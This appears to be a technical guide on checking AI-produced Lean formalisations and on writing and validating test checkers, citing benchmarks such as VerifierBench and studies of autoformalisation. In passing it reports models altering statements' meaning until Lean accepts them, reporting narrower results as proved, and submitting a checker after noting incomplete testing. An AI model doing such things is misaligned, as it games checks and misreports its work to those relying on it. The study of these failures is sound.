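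In paper 194, for example, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a substantial result but not the conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. A grader that checked only whether Lean accepted the code would count a paper's main theorem as verified even if the code left it out.

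For the other papers, somebody still has to compare the statements. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. In mid-November the Xena post's author wrote that for many of the papers nobody had done all the tests, but saw no reason to expect failures. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this an appeal to authority. If nobody has compared the statements, believing the result also means trusting the AI system that translated them.

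The post has three further questions for anyone who relies on Lean code: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, quotes these questions. The site applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. The kernels could not have found any of these mismatches. AI agents compared the statements with the files, and they may have missed others.

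### How much a reader has to check

A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs but has to understand every definition the statement depends on. If the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, which human experts have checked, understanding them may take a minute. But many research topics need definitions that Mathlib lacks. When the Xena post appeared, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

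The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is another example. The theorem lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, but a reader checking the statement needs only the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the relevant definitions. That is still a lot to check, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

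### Correct theorem, different proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate mathematics into a formal language. In the first, the theorem has already been translated correctly, and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to write a Lean proof. It succeeds when Lean accepts the proof. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text and preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

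Success at the first task is weak evidence that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model instead found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof from it. A grader that marked the written proof this way would have passed a wrong candidate answer.

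Such substitutions are likely if the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. A faithful translation of a wrong argument can never pass, so this procedure tends to replace the argument. It can also replace a correct argument, as in another of their examples, where the model left out a change of coordinates and proved the result more directly.

#### The Navier–Stokes example

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. Hales reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can blow up, meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time, when a suitable external force acts on the fluid. The written proof came with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the proof with parts of the code and found that some intermediate results differ between them.

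One example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, where N is a kind of derivative and F is a given smooth function of two periodic variables. The written version bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up φ. Let |k| be the frequency of a wave. Taking m derivatives multiplies its size by up to about |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by another |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions these terms have a finite sum, because any power above 2 is enough, so this step of the written argument seems sound. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, which requires one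 more derivative, but F has derivatives of every order, so this weaker bound can serve the same purpose.

The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions are identical, the written proof bounds an integral involving the difference between their pressures. The Lean proof bounds the same integral by a different argument. Its bound also depends on the size of the gradient of the difference between the two flows, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

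The dispute is about whether the written argument matches the code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that readers should not treat the code as a reason to trust the written proof, because Lean checked a different argument. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of the papers' "results". The differences between the written proof and the code contradict that description if "results" includes every lemma, but not if it means only the main theorems. A grader marking the written proof must therefore compare each step with the code.

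*KAPPA*, a set of AI agents for checking statistics papers, translates a paper's claims into formal statements. Wang (2026) reports that the agents follow the paper's own proof instead of looking for a new one. In a test on the uncorrected versions of three published papers, the agents found each paper's error at the step named in its public correction. When the same language model used Lean without this procedure, it reported some statements as proved although they were narrower than the paper's.

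### An ambiguity that no algorithm can resolve

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof relies on definitions that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook gives an equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 with integer coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The book then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If N exists, the remark is trivial. Otherwise r is undefined, and Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

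For any single value of n, a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one. An oracle for the halting problem, which determines whether a program ever stops, can therefore determine whether that n has a solution. To decide whether N exists, a machine with this oracle could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n without a solution, but if every n has one, the machine would never stop. The paper proves that for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, no machine with a halting oracle can decide in every case whether N exists.

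More complicated definitions make the problem harder. The definition of N has the form "there is an n such that for all x₁, …, xₖ …". Adding alternations of "for all" and "there is" creates problems that need ever stronger oracles, and no level of this hierarchy is enough for all of them. Bastounis and colleagues mean this when they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

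Default values keep Lean from exposing the ambiguity. The paper's example is the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, which has a solution for every n, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. In Lean, one can define N with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

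### How far the objections go

This is a worst-case result, and most textbook definitions do not contain an arbitrary equation in ten unknowns, so the theorem does not estimate how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary statement. It also concerns a translator that must always answer with either a faithful translation or a refusal. A grader can avoid this requirement by writing "if N is the smallest such number and r = 1/(N + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", or "there is a smallest such number, and …", because it can write both without knowing whether N exists. The first has an easy proof in every case, while the second is false if N does not exist. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes that a program can list the candidate readings of a sentence, although no procedure can always choose the faithful one. A grader can report its verdict for each reading, so the theorem seems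 to me a weaker reason for caution than the `sInf` example, which shows how easily a common library function can hide the problem.

Another reply is that experts can read many formal statements quickly. Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can find the fault in the Fermat example. This is a good reply when a statement is short and uses familiar library definitions, but it does not help much when the statement relies on 10,000 lines of new definitions.

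The Xena post describes Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is correctly stated. If the code's definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real group would be missing from the list, the formal theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. Many groups could have gone missing this way, so a successful proof is good evidence that the list is complete.

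A successful proof is strong evidence against errors that make a formal statement false, but almost none against errors that weaken it and make it too easy to prove. If the definition of one family were so broad that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove. Contradictory assumptions would also make it easy to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction. A proof is weaker evidence still if the AI that needed it could change the definitions.

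### How often automatic translations are faithful

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) defines faithfulness using a probability distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of a sentence. A candidate is ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is provably equivalent to a statement drawn from this distribution. This definition allows for several good translations, but it works poorly for known theorems, because any two statements that have proofs trivially imply each other. For example, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are provably equivalent, though Bastounis and colleagues use the pair as an example of a mistranslation. A useful test must require that the proof of each statement uses the other, or compare their meanings in some other way.

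*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) evaluates translations of 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Only GPT-5.2 judged the translations by the two newest models in the table. All figures in the table are shares of the 227 statements.

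| System | Compiled | Accepted | Translation errors found among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with Lean and search | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

Human reviewers found the errors in the agent's row, and AI reviewers found those in the other rows. Of the agent's 198 translations that compiled, 54 (27%) were wrong. Many of these errors came from repairs made in response to Lean's error messages. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to those messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted rose only from 45 to 127. The model often repaired its code by changing the meaning of the statement. When the model had Lean's feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations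 from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

One of the agent's errors involved a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Mathlib assigns the zero matrix as the default "inverse" of any matrix that has no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the formal statement. The statement concluded that the set contains the identity matrix, which is false for this set. In another error, the agent translated a condition about every loop in a region but never used the loop, so the condition always held.

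The newer models did much better. Reviewers attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the rest to the judge or to defects in the textbook statements. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The AI review had also missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, one-shot translation of a textbook statement now seems fairly reliable.

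These statements mostly use standard definitions, and a whole book or research paper is harder to formalise. In May 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had formalised large parts of 26 textbooks, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. The group claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Other users also criticised the project, but these were forum comments, not a systematic audit.

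Recent benchmarks try to cover this harder case. *MathAtlas* (2026) includes graduate-level definitions as well as theorems, and counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and keeps the original meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links phrases in the original to parts of the formal statement, with 4,982 links across 460 items. It includes the surrounding text because a sentence's meaning can depend on conventions set out earlier. A grader that translates one sentence out of context may miss, for instance, the convention that every ring in the book is commutative.

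Errors in definitions also accumulate when later work builds on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated formalisation effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### A procedure for checking a formal statement

Suppose a grader has to check the claim that every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes, and writes its own definition of a prime:

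```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

Under this definition, a number is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself. That includes 1, which mathematicians do not count as prime. The claim becomes slightly easier to prove, since 1 + 5 now counts as a way to write 6, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

The grader should finalize the statement before anyone looks for a proof, so that it cannot change during the search. A Lean program called Comparator supports this with two files, a challenge that contains the statement and a solution that contains the proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful check guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, one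 user recommends a separate challenge file because it makes the statement easy to inspect. KAPPA's agents compare each statement with the paper before they prove it, and afterwards record a fingerprint that would reveal a later change. In the prime example, however, preventing later changes would only preserve the mistake.

The next step is to test each new definition on known cases, including extreme ones such as 0, 1 and the empty set. Testing 2, 3, 4 and 5 would reveal nothing, because the definition is right for all of them. Testing 1 exposes the fault, since Lean accepts this proof that 1 is prime:

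```lean
example : IsPrime 1 := fun _ h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

Some definitions are too complicated to test directly, but the grader can try to prove simple consequences of them. For example, no prime divides two consecutive numbers, but this fails if the definition counts 1 as prime, because 1 divides everything. For a sporadic group, the grader could ask for a proof that the group has the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. The grader should also look for an example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, to check that they are consistent. It should then spend some time trying to disprove the statement, which would have caught the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

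A model that has not seen the original claim can then translate the formal statement back into words. This catches large changes best, such as a missing assumption. For the definition of a prime, the result would probably be "a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself", which many readers would accept even though it includes 1. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back can also be unfaithful, so the grader should ask the model to spell out the range of each variable and every default value.

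Finally, a second reader should compare the formal statement with the original claim in its context. The person who made the claim is a good choice because they know what they meant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that mathematicians can follow to verify their own papers with a frontier AI model. If the second reader is a language model, its agreement may not add much, because different models make similar mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Asking the model a specific question may help. When asked about particular parts of the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, although the prompts had already suggested that something was wrong.

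Human readers also disagree. In the random sample, pairs of reviewers gave the same judgement on 76% to 91% of translations. When two readers prefer different formal versions, Lean can sometimes show that the choice does not matter. Zhang and colleagues searched for proofs that each version implies the other, and required each proof to use the statement it started from. They found such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations, and the other 70 remained undecided. When a pair is undecided, the grader should give the user both readings, with a separate verdict for each.

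## Writing tests and other executable checks

When a candidate answer is a program, a booking or a set of function calls, a grader usually writes a checker, a short program that takes the answer and returns pass or fail. Writing a checker differs from solving the task because the checker must accept every valid solution, not just one, and reject everything else.

Suppose the task is to find two different elements in a list that add up to a target and return their positions, counting from 0. For the list [1, 4, 2, 3] and the target 5, a solver can return (0, 1), because 1 + 4 = 5. But (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2) are also correct. A checker that compares each answer with (0, 1) rejects three of the four valid answers.

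Language models are worse at writing checkers than at solving the same tasks. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), 15 models wrote executable specifications, which are Python conditions on a program's inputs and results. The models' solutions passed a strict evaluation more often than their specifications did. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write checkers that report a security flaw in the vulnerable version of a program but not in the fixed version. The agents could see the fix, but they succeeded on only 32.3% of the 300 tasks on average, and the best system on 45.3%.

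### How VerifierBench measures a checker

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each model the instruction and environment that a solver would get, plus the input and output format for the checker. The model had up to 90 minutes per task to explore, write a checker and test it on its own candidate answers. It did not see the original checker or the hidden cases that determined its score.

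The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and have 4,993 hidden cases. The 1,566 valid cases are one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants, of which 840 change only the presentation and 504 use a different implementation or route. The 3,427 invalid cases are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a wrong value, and 798 deliberate attacks on the checker. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks but removed 45 whose source materials had defects, mostly because a parser counted skipped tests as passes.

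They score checkers by normalized balanced accuracy:

score = A + R − 100

Here A is the percentage of valid cases that the checker accepts, and R is the percentage of invalid cases that it rejects. Both are averages over tasks, so every task counts equally, however many cases it has. A crash or a missing verdict earns no credit. A perfect checker scores 100, while one that always accepts or always rejects scores 0. Under plain accuracy, a checker that always rejects would score 69%, because 69% of the cases are invalid.

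### Results

Nineteen models, all working in the agent software Pi, scored between 10.6 (Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini) and 62.1 (GPT-6 Astra), with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 54.0. Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). Each model wrote its checkers only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

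| Task type | What the checker judges | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Function names and arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State | Actions and their effect on an environment, such as a shop's orders | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | A change to a software project | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

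The percentages in the table are averages over the 19 models. The gap between accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones comes mainly from state and code tasks. On tool calls, eight of the models were better at accepting than at rejecting. On state tasks, every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions.

Across all tasks, the checkers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attacks, depending on the model. A low rate alone does not make a checker reliable, because on code tasks GPT-5.1's checkers accepted none of the attacks but also none of the correct patches.

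Scores also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 when run in Claude Code instead of Pi, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. These programs differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

### Why false rejections cluster

Most false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case of their task, valid or not. For the nine models with task-by-task records, Yin and colleagues found that such checkers caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate run, 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 checkers rejected everything. The other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones.

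A single unnecessary condition can make a checker reject valid solutions. In one shopping task, the customer's order contains three office items: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. GPT-6 Astra's checker required three office items, but its keyword list for identifying them included "headset" and not "headphones". It therefore counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The design of the benchmark probably adds to the clustering. Many of the valid cases for a task are variants of one reference solution, so a checker that forbids a property they share can reject them all. For a bug in Django, a Python web framework, one of GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The task allows such changes, and all four valid patches in the benchmark make one, so the checker rejected all four. But it had accepted a patch that the model wrote itself,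 which changed a different file. A checker that rejects every valid case in the benchmark may still accept other valid solutions.

### A permitted query missing from a list

In a banking task, the agent has to submit a card application and record the reason for closing an account. Its tools include a read-only query of the customer's past disputes.

To prevent unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra's checker for this task rejected any solution that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list omitted the dispute query, which all nine valid cases use, so the checker rejected each case as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running any of the case's actions.

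The model had tested the checker on a solution that should pass, but the test failed because the model had used up its allowed runs in the environment and the checker could not replay the solution. The model wrote that its testing was incomplete and submitted the checker anyway. Even with more runs, this test could not have exposed the missing dispute query, because the model had left the query out of both the list and the test solution.

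The list was also a poor way to express the requirement. If the task forbids unrelated changes, the checker can compare the bank's records before and after the agent's actions. Queries that change nothing then don't affect the verdict.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checkers to unnecessary conditions like this one. In eight cases, the model had tested the checker only on solutions that the condition allowed. In the other eight, including the banking checker, no valid solution had fully passed. They chose these checkers to explain failures, so these counts do not measure how common each problem is.

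### More reasoning

Yin and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort. High effort raised the overall score by 0.5 points in Pi and lowered it by 1.3 in Claude Code. These small overall changes combine larger gains and losses. In Pi, the score rose by 3.8 points on code tasks and fell by 5.4 on state tasks.

On tool calls in Pi, high effort added 63 correct acceptances and lost none. It also added 128 false acceptances and corrected only three. The score for this group still rose by 3.9 points because the tool-call tasks have 2,214 invalid cases and only 734 valid ones, so the added errors are a smaller share of the invalid cases than the added correct acceptances are of the valid ones.

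Whether that is an improvement depends on what the checker is for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately added errors to the unit test results used to train a model. A model trained without these errors scored 20.8. When the errors gave the checker a score equivalent to 30, the trained model scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. A developer who uses a checker for training may therefore prefer the stricter of two checkers with equal scores.

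At high effort, the model also used up its environment runs more often. Each task allowed 20 runs for exploring and testing combined. In Pi, the model used all 20 on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4. On 30 of the 32 tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark that includes the banking task, it used them all before writing the first version of the checker.

### Tests that people wrote

Human-written tests can also reject valid solutions. One Django task asks for a fix to a date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The tests require the fixed code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a fix could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

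To find overly strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task description with its tests. They flagged a task only if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repair tasks that human reviewers had already screened, and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

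Aggarwal and Hu next had a language model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of the increase comes from the tests being weaker, since 29% of comparable patches passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The true share of wrongly rejected patches is therefore probably below 61%, though still large.

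This also affects VerifierBench, whose 47 code tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. Yin and colleagues kept only cases where the original tests agreed with their own label. A correct patch that the original tests reject therefore cannot appear among the valid cases, and a new checker that also rejects it loses no points.

Tests can also be too strict when they check for work that the task does not mention. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a SymPy task about a missing zero root. The tests also cover other problems that the reference patch happened to fix, so a patch that fixes only the reported problem may fail.

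Adding tests to catch more wrong patches can also reject more correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. Tests written by language models are especially prone to rejecting correct patches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

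### Revising a checker against labelled examples

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with candidate answers that already have the label "correct" or "incorrect". A language model writes several small sets of Python checks. The system then selects a set, shows the model up to ten of its false acceptances and ten of its false rejections, and asks for a diagnosis. The model uses the diagnosis to write up to three revised sets, and the system repeats this 20 times. At each round, it selects the set with the highest value of

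F1 + α√(log(1 + T)/(1 + t)) − βn + γg

F1 measures agreement with the labels. T is the number of selections so far, and t is the number of times the system has selected this set, so the second term favours sets that it has rarely tried. n is the number of checks. The last term rewards a set that correctly judges more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. g is 1 for such a set and 0 otherwise.

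The largest gain was on function calls, where the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1. Gemini-3.1 Pro's checks for the same tasks reached 96.4. The finished sets contained one to six checks.

Several first drafts seem to have rejected every answer, as in VerifierBench. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the first drafts of three of the five models scored exactly 38.8. GPT-4.1, which wrote the candidate answers, got 38 of the 60 problems wrong. A checker that rejects all 60 answers has an F1 of 2 × 38/(60 + 38), or 77.6%, for the label "incorrect" and 0 for "correct", which average to 38.8. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 25.7 to 39.5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, matches a change from accepting every answer to rejecting every answer.

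These scores come from the same labelled answers that guided the revisions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried the checks on another model's answers to the same questions. GPT-5.4's function-call checks, which had gained 55 points on the original answers, scored 49.7 both before and after revision. Gemini-3.1 Pro's still improved, from 23.7 to 74.3.

The checks also depend on a language model, which extracts the values that the Python code reads. The best set of checks for AIME compares the candidate's final answer with a value called `reference_answer`. If that value were always the true answer, the comparison would be nearly perfect, but the F1 was only 80.1. The model was probably supplying its own answer, which was sometimes wrong.

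When GPT-4.1 could call the finished checks on its own drafts, its accuracy rose by 17.0 percentage points on IFBench and 6.6 on AIME, but by only 1.6 on function calls. The system had developed the checks from GPT-4.1's answers to these same questions, so gains on new questions could be smaller.

### Turning claims about code into formal predicates

The method in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) does not need labelled answers. An agent explains something about a piece of code, and a language model restates the explanation as predicates, which are short formal claims such as "the program uses y at line 40". A logic program called Soufflé then tests whether the claims support the conclusion. For a bug in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value, the claims must satisfy

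uninitialized(x) and flow(x, y) and use(y)

In words, x has no initial value, the value of x passes to y, and the program uses y.

Sistla and colleagues had an agent explain 20 such bugs five times each. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid, but the system confirmed only 18 of them, mainly because the language model left out some of the claims. Combining the predicates from five attempts raised the number confirmed to 36, which covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The system returned "don't know" for the rest, including all 12 invalid explanations. But adding predicates can only make a rule of this form easier to satisfy, so combining attempts also increases the risk that a false claim will lead the system to confirm a bad explanation.

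They also asked an agent whether pairs of programs were equivalent. The agent was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the system caught 6 of these errors but rejected 3 correct answers. The system treats functions with different names as different, which exposed an agent's unfounded assumption that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites. It rejected a correct answer about a `switch` statement rewritten with `if` and `else` because the predicates could not express that the two forms were equivalent.

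Soufflé does not check whether the predicates describe the actual code, so an explanation with a false claim about the code can pass if its claims are consistent with each other. Sistla and colleagues leave this check to future work. The method also needs a new set of predicates for each kind of question, whereas AutoPyVerifier needs new labels.

### A procedure for validating a checker

The first step is to derive the requirements from the task, not from the details of one solution. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their judges work well for this. The judge lists everything the tests require, then marks each item as settled by the task description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open item, the judge tries to describe a reasonable, correct solution that would violate it. If such a solution exists, the checker should not require that item.

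In the task about two positions in a list, suppose that the solver should return `None` if no pair adds up to the target. The task leaves open which valid pair the solver returns, in which order, and whether as a tuple or a list. A checker that respects this is:

```python
def check(nums, target, answer):
    if answer is None:
        return not any(nums[i] + nums[j] == target
                       for i in range(len(nums)) for j in range(i))
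    i, j = answer
    return i != j and nums[i] + nums[j] == target
```

The grader should then confirm that a known correct answer passes, such as (0, 1) for the list [1, 4, 2, 3] and the target 5. This test would catch many of the checkers that reject everything. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some environment runs for it and treating a blocked run as unresolved, though they did not measure how much this helps. Carrying out the task can also help. In another shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 made the requested exchange in the environment and saved the result for comparison, and its checker accepted all nine valid solutions. In different software, the same model relied on an exchange it had never run successfully, and that checker rejected all nine.

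The next step is to try valid solutions that differ in ways the task allows. Here the checker accepts several, including (1, 0), (2, 3) and the list [3, 2]. For a tool call, the grader could omit an argument that has a default value. One of Qwen3.7 Plus's checkers treated an omitted argument of this kind as empty and rejected valid calls. The model's own tests missed the error because they always supplied the argument. It is better to get some of these solutions from a person or a different model, since the model that wrote the checker may repeat its assumptions.

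Near misses test for the opposite error, accepting a wrong answer. The list [3, 5] has no valid pair for the target 6. The checker correctly rejects (0, 0), which uses the 3 twice, but it accepts (0, −2) because position −2 in Python means the second element from the end, which here is the same 3. Checking `0 <= min(i, j) and max(i, j) < len(nums)` before computing the sum fixes this and also prevents a crash when a position is past the end of the list.

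Checking a test against near misses is equally important after someone loosens it. Aggarwal and Hu required every loosened test to fail the unrepaired code, pass the reference fix, and still pass the patches that had passed before. One loosened test met these conditions but accepted any absolute path that named the program pylint, including the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`.

Finally, the grader should alter the checker and see whether any verdict changes. Without `i != j`, the checker accepts (0, 0), so the cases above detect that alteration. But if the grader replaces the test for `None` with `return True`, no verdict changes, because none of the answers is `None`. The grader should add `None` as a wrong answer for the first list and as a correct answer for the second.

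Yin and colleagues tested their own cases this way. They made 1,410 alterations to the original checkers, and each changed the verdict on at least one case. Many removed or weakened a condition, which tests whether the cases can expose false acceptances. A grader should also make the checker stricter, for example by requiring i < j. The verdict on (1, 0) then changes from pass to fail, which shows that the cases can expose this kind of false rejection too.

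## Reading tool output and testing the tool itself

A log entry that shows only "fail" may be wrong because the grader misread a correct reply from the tool or because the tool's reply was wrong. A developer needs the tool's raw output to tell which. If a person reads the output and reaches a different verdict, the grader misread it. If the output supports the verdict, the developer can check the tool by sending the same query to another program that does the same job. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

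### Skipped tests that counted as passes

Yin and colleagues found many misreadings when they audited the benchmarks that supplied tasks for VerifierBench, their test of how well models write checkers. They dropped all 37 tasks they had planned to use from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a command line. In 35 of them, the fault was in the parser, the code that reads the output of the Python testing program pytest. The parser counted tests as passes when pytest had marked them SKIPPED, meaning they did not run, or XFAIL, meaning they failed as their author had expected. Yin and colleagues checked the saved output and found 248 records of this error, covering 190 test cases.

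Pytest made no mistake here, since its output showed which tests had not run. The information disappeared when the parser reduced several outcomes to two. One careless line of Python is enough to cause this:

```python
passed = all(status != "FAILED" for status in results.values())
```

The line gives `True` whenever no test failed, even if pytest skipped every test or `results` is empty. Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault. If the report contained no tests, the scoring software gave full credit, so a patch that changed nothing could pass. The parser for those tasks also wrongly counted the characters `<-` in the output as a test result.

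A safer version starts from the names of the tests that have to pass, which the developer fixes before the run:

```python
def read_tests(results, required):
    seen = [results.get(name) for name in required]
    if "FAILED" in seen:
        return "fail"
    if seen and all(status == "PASSED" for status in seen):
        return "pass"
    return "undecided"
```

This returns "pass" only if every required test ran and passed. If nothing failed but a test is missing or did not run, the result is "undecided".

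The last two Terminal-Bench tasks had other defects. One is to write a filter that removes JavaScript from web pages. The check opens a page in a browser and looks for an alert. If the browser failed to start or timed out, no alert appeared, so the check passed. In the other task, repeated runs of the check gave opposite verdicts on the same candidate answer, which a single run could not have revealed.

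### Crashes, cut-off messages and unresolved expressions

A grader can also record a timeout or a crash as a wrong answer. A program returns an exit code when it ends, and 0 normally means success. On Linux, a program that runs out of memory often ends with code 137, while pytest ends with code 1 if a test failed. A grader that treats every code except 0 as a wrong answer marks both as wrong, although 137 may only mean that the computer had too little memory. Code 0 doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because pytest can return it after skipping every test.

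VerifierBench records a crash, a timeout or a garbled reply as "no valid decision". For one of the 19 models, these missing decisions made up 43% of the valid solutions its checkers did not accept, while for at least one other model they made up none. The true share of failed runs could be higher, because a checker that catches its own error and returns FAIL counts as having made a decision, even if it never finished the check.

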